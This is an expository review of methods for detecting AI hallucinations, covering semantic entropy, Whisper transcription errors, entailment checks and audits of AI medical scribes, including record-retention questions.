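Consistent errors are common. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 more answers to each question that a model had got wrong, and separated the errors that appeared every time from those that varied. Semantic entropy distinguished the varying errors from correct answers with a ROC AUC of 82% to 92%. For the repeated errors, the AUC was 36% to 54%, about as good as guessing or worse. It can be worse than guessing because semantic entropy treats variation as a sign of error, and some correct answers vary more than these errors, which by definition stay the same.

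Larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer errors that varied between runs than smaller ones did, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. As models improve, repeated runs may therefore miss a growing share of their remaining errors. The 79.0% above came from models released in 2023, and results are worse on newer ones. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy on GPT-5.4 with seven sets of questions and got a ROC AUC of 48% to 62%. Depending on the question set, all the answers fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions on which models hallucinated.

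Some of this failure comes from the grouping. Pawar and colleagues converted the answers into embeddings and grouped those that were similar enough, instead of testing whether they implied each other. One of their tasks was to read handwritten cheques, and two readings that differ by a single digit probably have very similar embeddings. Standard semantic entropy scored 50.0% on that task, while a variant that uses the degrees of similarity without grouping the answers scored 77.4%, so the answers must have varied in ways that the grouping hid. But the variant scored only 54.9% on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, so better grouping wouldn't solve the whole problem.

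*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analysed the questions on which all of a model's answers agreed. In some collections of questions, nearly half of those answers were wrong. Semantic entropy is 0 for every such question, so it can't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. The researchers instead used the model's logits, the raw scores it computes for each token before converting them into probabilities. The logits separated right from wrong answers with a ROC AUC of 59% to 67%, which is better than guessing but too weak to rely on. A user also needs access to the logits, which many commercial services don't provide.

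A second language model is more helpful for detecting repeated errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a probe on a second model's internal states as it read the first model's answer. Adding this probe to one trained on the first model improved the detection of repeated errors in all 16 comparisons. Two models can still share an error if both learned it from the same web pages.

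*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) suggests that repeated runs can expose some hallucinations. In nine Qwen and Llama models, 16% to 47% of hallucinated outputs occurred when the model had given the right answer a probability of at least 20% just as it settled on a wrong one. If the right answer has a 20% chance in each run, ten runs have about an 89% chance of producing it at least once. In the remaining cases, the right answer may never appear, and repeated runs reveal a problem only if the wrong answers differ.

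Long answers are harder still, because each sentence depends on the ones before it. If a model gives someone the wrong university, the next sentence may name a professor there with high confidence. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this in four Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim. The later false claims were also almost four times as numerous, so the signal was weakest where most of the errors were. These are small models, and the effect could be larger or smaller in the leading ones.

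### Correct answers that vary

The first premise can also fail, because a question may have several right answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." A model that names each faction half the time has a semantic entropy of 0.69 nats, although all its answers are correct.

Researchers wrote 539 questions with one right answer each, and matching versions that accepted any of several answers. They then measured how much a model's accuracy improves when a program discards the most uncertain answers, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect. Averaged over five models, semantic entropy scored 0.589 on the questions with one answer and 0.429 on those with several. All 16 methods tested did worse on the questions with several answers. The score for asking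 the model to state its confidence fell the most, from 0.611 to 0.262.

An image prompt is an extreme case of a question with many right answers. A perfect generator asked for ten pictures of "a doctor in a hospital" would vary the doctor's face, the furniture and the light. A checker would therefore have to compare only the details that the prompt or the facts determine. Suppose a generator draws ten ethanol molecules, and a vision-language model counts two carbon atoms in six of them, three in three and four in one. The entropy of these counts is again 0.90 nats, but here the variation does reveal errors, because every ethanol molecule has two carbon atoms.

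Asking that question, however, requires knowing that the number of carbon atoms is fixed and the background colour can vary. A checker like FAGER, which lists the facts a prompt implies before examining the picture, needs much of the same knowledge. The vision-language model's misreadings would also add variation, so a correct set of pictures could look inconsistent.

Image generators also repeat their mistakes, as Midjourney does with its default images. When a generator always draws a doctor as a man in a white coat, the lack of variation is the fault. A check that treats consistency as a good sign would score that generator higher than one that draws a realistic range of doctors.

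### Two runs of Whisper

Speech should suit the method better than images do, because a clear recording has only a few acceptable transcripts. In the best-known study to use it, *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues took interviews from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut nearly 40 hours of audio from 437 people into 13,140 clips of about a sentence each, 5,335 from people with aphasia and 7,805 from a control group. In April and May 2023, they ran every clip through OpenAI's Whisper service twice.

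In one clip, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The April and May transcripts both began "Take the bread and add butter". The April transcript continued "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", while the May transcript described dipping sticks in egg wash. The misheard words were the same in both runs, and only the invented words changed. In this example, comparing the runs distinguished a hallucination from an ordinary error, which word error rate can't do.

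Koenecke and colleagues looked for clips whose two Whisper transcripts differed by several tokens and for which Whisper had produced more text than the human transcript contained. They reviewed these by hand and confirmed hallucinations in 187 clips. Some clips had hallucinations in both runs and others in only one, for a total of 312 hallucinated transcripts. The study's rate of 1.4% is the share of clips with a hallucination in at least one run (187 of 13,140). About 1.2% of all transcripts from the two runs were hallucinated.

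The researchers judged 38% of the hallucinated transcripts to be harmful. The largest group, 19% of all hallucinated transcripts, contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes. When a speaker described the fire department rescuing a father and a cat, Whisper added a "blood-soaked stroller". Invented names, relationships or health conditions appeared in 13%, and 8% imitated video presenters or pointed to websites. For example, Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" to a sentence about Cinderella dancing with the prince.

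Hallucinations affected 1.7% of the clips from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. Pauses may explain part of the difference. On average, 41% of a clip from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% in the control group. Clips with a larger share of silence were more likely to produce hallucinations.

The study shows that repeated runs can help researchers find hallucinations in a large collection, but not that the method works without a reference, since the filter also used human transcripts and people made the final decision. Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge that their count is probably too low, because the filter excluded any hallucination that was the same in both runs.

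Whisper's design may make such stable hallucinations common. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* explains that Whisper first searches for the most probable transcript and switches to random sampling only if its confidence signals are poor. If the online service worked the same way, a hallucination that passed the confidence test on the first attempt would tend to be the same in every run. Comparing runs would then mostly reveal clips that had failed the confidence test. A user could force random sampling on every clip, but correct transcripts of unclear words would then vary too.

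The system that Koenecke and colleagues tested is also old. When they ran the 187 clips again in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 still produced hallucinations. One clip in a random sample of 250 produced a hallucination that had not appeared in either earlier run. They found no comparable hallucinations when they ran the 187 clips through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. That comparison favoured the other services because it used only clips on which Whisper had failed. Human labels in HALAS have since shown that Nvidia's recognisers hallucinate too.

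### The same phrases from different recognisers

Comparing two recognisers instead of two runs avoids some of these problems, but recognisers often invent the same words. In HALAS, Barański and colleagues found 13 words and phrases, such as "thank you", that all seven recognisers invented, and another five that were each invented by six of the seven. On average, a recogniser's ten most common invented phrases made up 55% of its hallucinations, and the top 30 made up 75%. For Nvidia's Parakeet, the top ten made up 83%.

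If two recognisers both write "thank you" for an unclear clip, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that anybody said it. Agreement on an unusual sentence is much stronger evidence, because two recognisers are unlikely to invent the same one. The HALAS counts don't show how often recognisers invent the same phrase for the same clip, and this would be hard to measure from the collection because Barański and colleagues chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed.

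A second model may be a better check on a chatbot than on a transcript. The wrong answers that Qwen repeated were mostly unique to it, while much of the text that speech recognisers invent comes from a small set of phrases they share. The two findings aren't directly comparable, because the first is about answers to the same questions and the second is about invented text across a whole collection.

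Invented text can also recur within the transcript of one long recording. Whisper transcribes long audio in segments and can use the previous segment's text as context for the next. Ahn, Chae and colleagues (2026) warn in *Whisper-CD* that this can amplify errors. Seeing the same odd phrase several times in a transcript is therefore no reason to trust it.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score needs only one run, because it comes from the probabilities that the model computed while generating the text. Whisper provides three signals from a single run. The average log-probability measures how probable the chosen tokens were. The compression ratio measures how much the text shrinks when compressed, and is high when the text repeats itself. The no-speech probability is the model's estimate of how likely it is that the clip contains no speech.

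*From Text Metrics to Model Internals* tested a detector that used all three signals. It reached an F1 of only 23.6%, slightly worse than flagging every transcript in the test set. This is partly because the HALAS dataset has few loops and no clips without speech, so two of the signals rarely applied. The detector therefore relied mostly on the average log-probability, which is also low when a word is merely hard to hear. Detectors that read the decoder's internal states did far better on the same recordings.

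Averages can also hide a single doubtful word. *Pisets* (2026), a transcription system for lectures and interviews, uses Whisper's probabilities to mark each word as certain or uncertain. A word may consist of several tokens, and the system's developers found that scoring the word by its lowest token probability worked better than using the average.

*Detecting Whisper Hallucinations with Local Confidence Contrasts* (Corpataux, Scius-Bertrand and Wolf, 2026) looks at changes in probability between neighbouring tokens instead. Suppose the tokens in a sentence have probabilities of 0.90, 0.92, 0.45 and 0.91. The third token stands out because of the sudden drop. A recording that is noisy throughout might have values near 0.5 everywhere and no sharp drop. On FLEURS, a collection of read sentences, adding this measure to a detector consistently improved on a baseline and gave an average precision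 of 0.64. This score can't be compared directly with the F1 score for Whisper's own signals, because average precision covers all thresholds and F1 covers only one.

A sudden drop in confidence may mark only the start of a longer invented passage. Chakrabarti found that a language model's uncertainty rose at the first false claim and then fell by half within one token. If Whisper's decoder behaves similarly, confidence might drop at "thank" and recover by "you for watching", because those words commonly follow. A detector would then have to flag the words after the drop as well.

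Some wrong words cause no drop in confidence. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, found that in heavy noise, 10% to 20% of Whisper's tokens were wrong despite high confidence scores. Familiar wording can make a word probable even when the audio gives it little support. The replay test in *Residual Stream Contrast* addresses this problem.

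## Checking summaries and clinical notes against their source

A summary is easier to check than an answer that a chatbot writes from memory, because its source document already exists and a program can usually read it. Failing to find support for a claim is also stronger evidence of an error, because a claim that the document doesn't support doesn't belong in the summary, even if it is true.

### Testing for entailment

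The usual test is entailment. A source entails a sentence if a careful reader who accepted the source would also have to accept the sentence. For example, if a medical record contains "She took ibuprofen until March, when it upset her stomach", it entails "She has taken ibuprofen" and contradicts "She has never taken ibuprofen". It neither entails nor contradicts "Ibuprofen relieved her pain", which may be true but has no support in the record. A summary should contain only sentences that its source entails.

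An automatic checker splits the summary into claims, as the programs that check chatbots do. It gives each claim to a language model along with the source, or the passages that seem most relevant, and the model assigns the claim one of the three verdicts.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent test by Chung and colleagues of AI checkers on summaries of hospital stays. With access to the patient's record, the best checker agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements. At that rate, they would disagree on about three statements in a 40-statement summary. Like any accuracy figure, 93.2% doesn't show how many of the errors the checker caught.

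Some disagreements are about how much a reader may infer. If the record gives a temperature of 39.5°C and the summary mentions a fever, most doctors would accept it, but a strict checker could object that nobody wrote "fever". Fox and colleagues cite researchers at a clinical documentation software vendor who lowered the flagged rate on one set of notes from 35.2% to 9.1% by counting clinically reasonable inferences as supported.

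Entailment checks also miss omissions, because they only check statements that appear in the summary. A summary that leaves out a drug allergy can pass with every sentence supported. In a companion study, Fox and colleagues found that language models could tell notes with added or altered content from clean ones, scoring 0.79 to 0.94 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. For notes with missing content, the scores were only 0.50 to 0.63.

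Omissions can be found by reversing the check, which means listing the facts in the source and looking for each one in the note. One program that did this caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. A single long prompt that followed the same procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, so both missed most of the notes with omissions.

### The two links in an AI scribe

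An AI scribe records a medical consultation and writes a clinical note for the doctor to check and sign. A speech recogniser first transcribes the audio, and a language model then writes the note from the transcript. The transcript should match what people said, and the note should follow from the transcript, but either step can introduce errors.

Glauser (2026), in *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*, reports that an AI scribe used by Nihal Haque, a geriatrician in Toronto, recorded a patient from Iran as being from Iraq. Haque attributes the error to the transcription. If the transcript and the note both contain "Iraq", the note will pass an entailment check against the transcript. The check might even reject a correct note. If the language model had taken "Iran" from the patient's file, the note would be right but would contradict the transcript. The mistake can be found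 only by listening to the audio or asking somebody who knows the patient.

Fox and colleagues found that the second link failed in a consultation about an injured wrist. The clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb and wrist still, but immediately withdrew the suggestion, saying "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". The scribe's note still contained "Thumb spica applied". The scribe had received the consultation as text, so the error can't have come from speech recognition.

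A check against the transcript can find this error, but only if the checker reads far enough. A program that retrieves only the passage most similar to "Thumb spica applied" may find the original proposal and miss the next sentence, which cancelled it.

### One note in three

The wrist example comes from an audit of three commercial scribes. Fox and colleagues ran the products on 142 consultations, mostly in August 2026. In 57 of these, real British clinicians saw actors. Another 45 were simulated American outpatient visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. One product, Scribe A, wrote two notes per consultation and the others wrote one, for a total of 565 notes.

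Claude Opus 5 checked every note for errors 12 times, looking for a different kind in each of the first 11 passes and for anything else in the last. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to examine. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each compared these with the full note and transcript, under instructions to reject any possible error if they could defend doing so. GPT-5.4 decided the cases where they disagreed. This left 618 findings, which include repeats and may amount to about 265 distinct errors. At least one finding appeared in 177 of the notes, or 31.3%.

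Some of the errors could harm a patient. One note recorded half the prescribed dose of paracetamol. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note listed an aspirin allergy. That error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two of the products described physical examinations that supposedly took place during telephone calls.

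Other errors may be less common in real use. The scribes had no access to patient records and sometimes invented a name, a sex or a date. Without these two groups of findings, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

The reviewers used the transcript that came with each consultation rather than one made by the scribe, so they could also catch mishearings. Scribe C replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an allergy tablet. The names sound alike and Scribe C worked from audio, so its recogniser may have misheard the word, but its language model could also have made the substitution. A check against the scribe's own transcript would have missed a mishearing but could have caught a substitution by the language model.

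Scribe A received text instead of audio, and 21.3% of its notes had an error, compared with 40.4% and 42.3% for the two products that received audio. The products also differ in other ways, so the gap may not be due to speech recognition, and Fox and colleagues warn against ranking them.

### How the review standard changes the result

The headline figure depends heavily on how strict the reviewers were. Fox and colleagues compared different reviewers' verdicts on 115 of the notes, which had 1,295 possible errors. Under the lenient instruction, reviewers were to keep any finding that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even a minor one.

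| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors confirmed | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits | strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The result could therefore have been "nearly every note" instead of "one note in three" with a different instruction, or "more than half" with the same instruction and a different model. Fox and colleagues don't consider any of these the true rate. A hospital that compares two scribes should at least use the same reviewer and instruction for both.

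A physician who co-wrote the study upheld 20 of 21 findings without knowing which ones the panel had confirmed, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But they also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw to be real errors, so their agreement isn't enough to show that the findings are correct. Either the panel was discarding many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible mistake.

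Fox and colleagues carried out the study at Composo, which sells evaluation tools, so they have an interest in persuading buyers that scribes need testing. They didn't use Composo's products in the study, and they published their prompts, verdicts and all 618 findings. They withheld the names of the scribes and the full notes, so other researchers can repeat the method but can't verify the figure for each scribe.

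The study also lacks a comparison with doctors' notes. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of the vendor's AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. In another study they cite, 30 raters who didn't know who had written each note scored notes from 11 AI scribes below those from human note-takers on every measure of quality. This is some evidence that AI scribes do worse, but a tired doctor typing from memory at the end of the day may write worse notes than the human note-takers in a test.

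### The Ontario audit

Ontario's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, tested scribes before it approved them for sale to doctors. It gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals judged the notes. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), all 20 approved systems made errors:

- Nine fabricated content, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned or a statement that there were "no masses found".
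- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

These figures count systems rather than notes. If each system wrote one note per recording, between 9 and 18 of the 40 notes contained a fabrication. Two recordings are too few to estimate how often this happens in practice. The test may also have been too easy on the vendors, who produced the notes unsupervised and could have run the recordings several times, although they had to attest that they hadn't edited the results. Because the evaluators knew what the recordings contained, they could catch errors from transcription or note-writing, but the published results don't show which step introduced a wrong drug.

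Accuracy had little influence on which systems Supply Ontario approved. It counted for 4% of the total score, and a vendor could score zero on it and still qualify. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20.

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors came up in testing, not in real use, and that doctors make the final decisions, according to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026). He added that scribes save doctors about five hours of clerical work a week. His point about testing is only partly reassuring, because Supply Ontario approved these systems after seeing the errors. Supply Ontario refused to give accuracy and security more weight in future, but agreed to set minimum scores and to study whether scribes could require doctors to confirm they had checked each note.

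Several physicians objected that the audit offered little evidence about current practice. Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton, told Glauser that the tests dated from 2024 and that models have improved a lot since then. He and Bolu Ogunyemi, the president of the Canadian Medical Association, also stressed that doctors are responsible for checking the notes, which Ogunyemi compared to reviewing the work of a medical student. Will Falk, a health-care consultant quoted in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), argued that every serious deployment is designed on the assumption that doctors will do this review.

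The 2024 results are old. The audit by Fox and colleagues suggests that newer scribes still make serious errors, but the two audits used such different standards that comparing them can't show how much the products have improved.

Some doctors did not think the coverage had overstated the problem. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, family doctors who use scribes, argue that the hallucinations mattered less than Supply Ontario's reliance on vendors' own statements about privacy and security.

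### How much a doctor's review can catch

A doctor who heard the conversation can catch errors from both links, and in that respect is a better verifier than an entailment checker. Haque noticed that his scribe had described a patient who had two drinks a week as abstaining from alcohol, and he corrected it. Doctors can also make the first link more reliable. Li repeats important details aloud, and others spell out the names of drugs.

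But nobody has shown that this review catches most errors. Fox and colleagues didn't test it, but they cite a vendor's study in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed many errors, or the automated reviewer may have flagged too much. Fox and colleagues also mention a workshop run by Britain's medicines regulator, where participants warned that doctors may check less carefully as a scribe proves reliable.

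Fox and colleagues explain that a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review isn't a medical device in Great Britain, because the regulator relies on that review.

### The missing "null"

In August 2026, the patient watchdog Healthwatch England publicised a case in which this safeguard failed. In *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that a patient was led to believe they had demyelination, a kind of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The test result was "null demyelination", but the scribe had left out "null".

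The recogniser may have caused this error by missing a short, unexpected word, so that the note was faithful to a wrong transcript. Or the transcript may have been correct, and the language model may have dropped the word when it wrote the note. An entailment check against the transcript could have caught only the second error. It is unclear from the published account which one occurred.

The error could be proved because the test result existed separately from the conversation. Most of what people say in a consultation has no such separate evidence. Stanciuc describes another note, which said a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac. The doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed the drug, but no laboratory report could show that the discussion never happened.

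For *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), Healthwatch England collected 44 stories from people who chose to respond, so the stories don't show how common scribe errors are. One health professional spotted a wrong diagnosis in a summary of their own appointment and was told it was a typo. Another patient was pleased that a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes cause more or fewer errors than doctors who write their own notes.

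### What deleting the recording removes

The recording is the only complete reference for what people said, but health services often advise deleting it. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows organisations to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless they need them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. The Ontario Medical Association advises doctors to make sure vendors keep recordings and transcripts no longer than the service requires, and never for more than 30 days.

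There are good reasons for this. BLG (2026), a Canadian law firm, explains that regulators consider recordings and full transcripts high-risk because a voice can identify a person, a microphone can pick up things nobody meant to record, and a breach would expose more information. The Auditor General describes a 2024 breach at an Ontario hospital, where an unapproved transcription tool recorded patient information at a meeting and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff.

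Fear of a leak may also affect what patients say. In a poll of 4,039 adults for Healthwatch England, 48% were comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, but only 23% when discussing domestic abuse. If clinics kept the recordings for years, people would probably be more reluctant.

If the recording and transcript are deleted and only the note remains, nobody can check whether the note follows from the transcript or whether the transcript matched the speech. A clinic may delete the recording as soon as the doctor signs the note, which can be before the patient has read it. One patient with a communication disability told Healthwatch England that the notes in the NHS app matched neither their memory of the appointment nor what they had meant to say. Without a recording, the patient and doctor have only their memories to settle such a dispute.

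NHS England states in a June 2026 version of its guidance that an organisation has met a patient's right to have an error corrected once it has corrected the note and deleted the recording and transcript. This works when everyone agrees on what the note should contain. In a dispute, however, the deleted recording could have shown what people said, though not whether it was true, since a doctor can state the wrong diagnosis aloud. Patients can request a copy of a recording, and the organisation must then pause deletion, but this helps only if they ask before the recording is deleted.

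A hospital that deletes every recording also can't later measure its scribe's error rate on real patients. As a compromise, it could use the exception for monitoring to keep a random sample of recordings for a limited period, tell patients about it, and have people compare the audio with both the transcript and the note. A 30-day limit for all recordings would give patients some time to object if they see their notes promptly. Keeping only the transcripts would avoid storing people's voices, but then no one could detect a mishearing such as "Iraq" for "Iran" from what remained.

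## Does speech need verification methods of its own?

Koudounas and colleagues, who designed the SHALLOW scores for comparing a transcript with a human record, argue that speech needs verification methods of its own. Their reasoning comes down to four claims:

1. Checkers compare generated text with facts about the world.
2. Checkers compare a generated picture with its prompt.
3. A transcript has to be faithful only to the sound.
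4. Methods built for one kind of reference don't serve another.

They write that hallucinations in text "primarily" concern factual errors, but they say without qualification that the existing frameworks for text are "not applicable" to speech recognition. If they are right, a hospital that wants to check its transcripts can use little of the much larger body of work on chatbots.

### Summaries already have a source

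The claim about text is too broad, because a summary has to agree with its document even if the document is false, just as a transcript has to agree with its recording.

In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) built a check of this kind that doesn't search for facts. They gave a language model a news article followed by a sentence that either kept to the article or added an unsupported detail. They then used a probe to predict, from the model's internal state at the final full stop, whether the article supported the sentence. The probe had F1 scores of 97% and 99% on two collections of news. These were easy cases, because another language model had written the unsupported details on request. On short stories whose last sentence contradicts something earlier, F1 fell to 75%. In one of these stories, a bald character goes for a haircut. A reader has to know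 what a haircut is to see the contradiction, so even a check against a document requires some knowledge of the world.

Koudounas and colleagues could reply that a document, unlike a recording, is already text, which a machine can read with few mistakes. This is a better reason to treat speech separately than the kind of truth involved, but it concerns how hard the reference is to read and doesn't change the definition of a hallucination.

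### Prompts bring in facts

The claim about pictures leaves out facts that a prompt only implies, such as the number of carbon atoms in a molecule of ethanol. Some picture checkers cover such facts. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* describes UNIHD, a 2024 program that checks both written descriptions of pictures and pictures made from prompts. It covers objects, their attributes, scenes and factual knowledge.

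A picture can be wrong about a fact that nobody mentioned, but a transcript can't, because it only has to match what the speaker said. On this point, Koudounas and colleagues are right that speech is different. The difference remains even if the prompt is the only reference for a picture and knowledge just helps to interpret it. One can argue for that view on the grounds that facts matter here only because the prompt brings them in, and that a prompt can also set them aside, as a request for the Eiffel Tower in Rome does.

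### What a listener has to know

A transcript is right if it matches what was said, but a listener often needs other knowledge to work out what that was. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from medical dictation. The speaker said "Forxiga", the name of a diabetes drug, and Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribed it as "forxa". When the researchers asked the same model to correct its draft without the recording, it used its knowledge of drugs to restore the right name. When it also had the recording, it left the mistake uncorrected.

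Some developers supply such knowledge deliberately. *Retrieval Augmented Generation based context discovery for ASR* (2025) describes a recogniser that receives a list of relevant terms along with the audio.

Recognisers also depend on context when nobody supplies a list. Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, replaced the part of a recording that contains a given word with silence. They then measured how much less probable the right word became. For a word of one token, the measure is

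evidence factor = P(word | earlier words, original audio) / P(word | earlier words, edited audio)

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the factor is 1.5. Sailor and colleagues count a factor of 2 or less as weak dependence on the sound. By that standard, between 33% and 49% of the single words a recogniser got right depended only weakly on their own stretch of audio, averaged over three collections of speech. A recogniser's accuracy didn't predict its share of weakly dependent words. Granite Speech 4.1 had the lowest average word error rate of the six recognisers tested, at 5.2%, but 44% of its correct words showed weak dependence.

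The recognisers then transcribed the edited recordings, in which silence had replaced a word. They still wrote 76% to 83% of the missing words in the fifth with the lowest factors, but only about 1% in the fifth with the highest. Sailor and colleagues caution that a low factor doesn't prove that the recogniser predicted a word from context alone, because neighbouring sounds may carry traces of it. Their method needs the correct transcript, so it can't check a new one.

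A transcript still has to match what the speaker said, even when a listener uses outside knowledge to work that out. For example, a listener who hears something between "Forxa" and "Forxiga" uses knowledge of drugs to decide which one the speaker said. Spelling is the main exception, since a recording doesn't contain the spelling of a name.

### When knowledge misleads

Checking a transcript against known facts is risky because the checker can reject a false statement that the speaker really made and accept a true one that the recogniser invented.

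Kudryavtsev and colleagues measured a related problem by having Gemini 2.5 Flash correct its own drafts with and without the audio. The table shows how often the model introduced an error into a draft that had none.

| Recordings | Without audio | With audio |
|---|---|---|
| Russian science sentences in a synthetic voice | 31.9% | 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% |
| English medical dictation | 12.8% | 2.3% |

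In one case, the model changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing", which is just as plausible in a medical record. Word error rate did not reveal such errors. On medical dictation, it improved more without the audio (0.88 percentage points) than with it (0.79), partly because the version without audio also joined words that the human transcript writes as one.

When the draft came from another recogniser, the model also fixed more of the existing errors with the audio than without it. Whisper wrote "oxyconosol" for oxiconazole, an antifungal. Without the recording, Gemini changed this to "oxycontin", an opioid painkiller, but with the recording it found the right drug. It also corrected Whisper's "see you soon" to "seizure".

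The instructions differed between the two versions, so the audio may not account for the whole effect. But the instructions without audio were stricter about leaving doubtful words alone, which should have reduced the damage. A more serious limit is that Voxtral, an open speech model that rarely edits its drafts, didn't show the same pattern. The danger seems to come from models that overcorrect. *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) describes a similar mistake by GPT-4, which misinterpreted a transcription of "Duolingo" and replaced it with something worse.

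*Afrispeech Semantics* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can distinguish what a recording supports from what is only plausible. The model is given a recording and a statement that is reasonable in context but that the speaker neither made nor implied. It fails if it accepts the statement.

A transcript checker can therefore use knowledge to suggest what a speaker may have said, as long as the audio decides.

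### Text measures inside SHALLOW

The claim that methods don't carry over is hard to reconcile with SHALLOW itself, whose semantic score compares two texts using embeddings, BERTScore and an entailment model, all of which came from research on written language. Measures borrowed from text can also perform about as well as those developed for speech. On Whisper large-v3's transcripts in HALAS, *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* reports a ROC AUC of 82.3% for BERTScore and 81.9% for character error rate.

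Question-and-answer checks can also be applied to speech transcripts. In *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models*, Pulikodan, K and colleagues (2025) had a language model write questions from a human transcript. A second model answered them twice, once from the human transcript and once from the recogniser's output, and a third compared the answers. Their answer error rate is the share of questions on which the two answers differ in meaning.

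On audiobooks, a version of Wav2Vec2 had a word error rate of 2.8% and an answer error rate of 26.4%. Some of that gap may be noise from the language models, but Pulikodan and colleagues don't report how often two answers based on the same text would differ. The method shares a weakness with question-based picture checks. The questions come from the reference, so they may not cover a sentence that the recogniser added.

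All these methods need a human transcript. Once that exists, checking the output means comparing two texts, so text methods work. The language-model judge in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* did much worse without a human transcript. Koudounas and colleagues are therefore right that speech needs its own methods for reading the recording, but wrong that it needs them for comparing the results.

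In *OmniHallu*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these two jobs. For pictures, video and sound alike, their program splits a text into atomic claims, then gives the claims to models suited to the medium. Splitting helped everywhere, and without it the scores fell by 6.6 to 7.9 percentage points. But the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and correct claims was 82% to 83% on pictures and 73% to 74% on sound. Yang and colleagues attribute this gap partly to the audio models, which are much smaller than the best vision models. The sound tasks involved descriptions of noises, so they show that splitting can work with audio but not that it can check a transcript.

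Transcripts are a poor fit for atomic claims. Some of the most common hallucinations in HALAS, such as "okay" and "you", make no claim. The language-model judge caught only 40% of single-word hallucinations, even when given the human transcript, while a detector based on text measures caught 67%.

### Adapting an attention method

*Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, April 2026) contains the best direct test of whether a text method can work on audio alone. It starts from Lookback Lens, a method for detecting when a language model strays from a supplied document. When a model writes a token, each of its attention heads divides its attention among the earlier parts of the input and output. Lookback Lens compares the attention on the document with the attention on the words the model has already written.

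Waldendorf and colleagues replaced the document with the audio:

audio ratio = A / (A + W)

Here A is a head's attention to the audio and W is its attention to the words already written. The ratio leaves out the prompt, which contains only instructions. If a head gives 60% of its attention to the audio, 20% to earlier words and 20% to the prompt, the ratio is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If it gives 10% to the audio and 70% to earlier words, the ratio is 0.125. The program averages each head's ratio over all the tokens in a transcript. A simple classifier then learns which heads' ratios indicate a hallucination.

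A high ratio doesn't guarantee that the model is following the speech. In one of Voxtral's heads, attention moved steadily along the recording during a correct transcription but stayed near the start during a hallucination. The researchers therefore added a measure of how similar a head's attention is from one token to the next, and two measures of how widely it spreads. The similarity measure makes sense for speech because the words come in the same order as the sounds, whereas a summary can take its facts from anywhere in a document.

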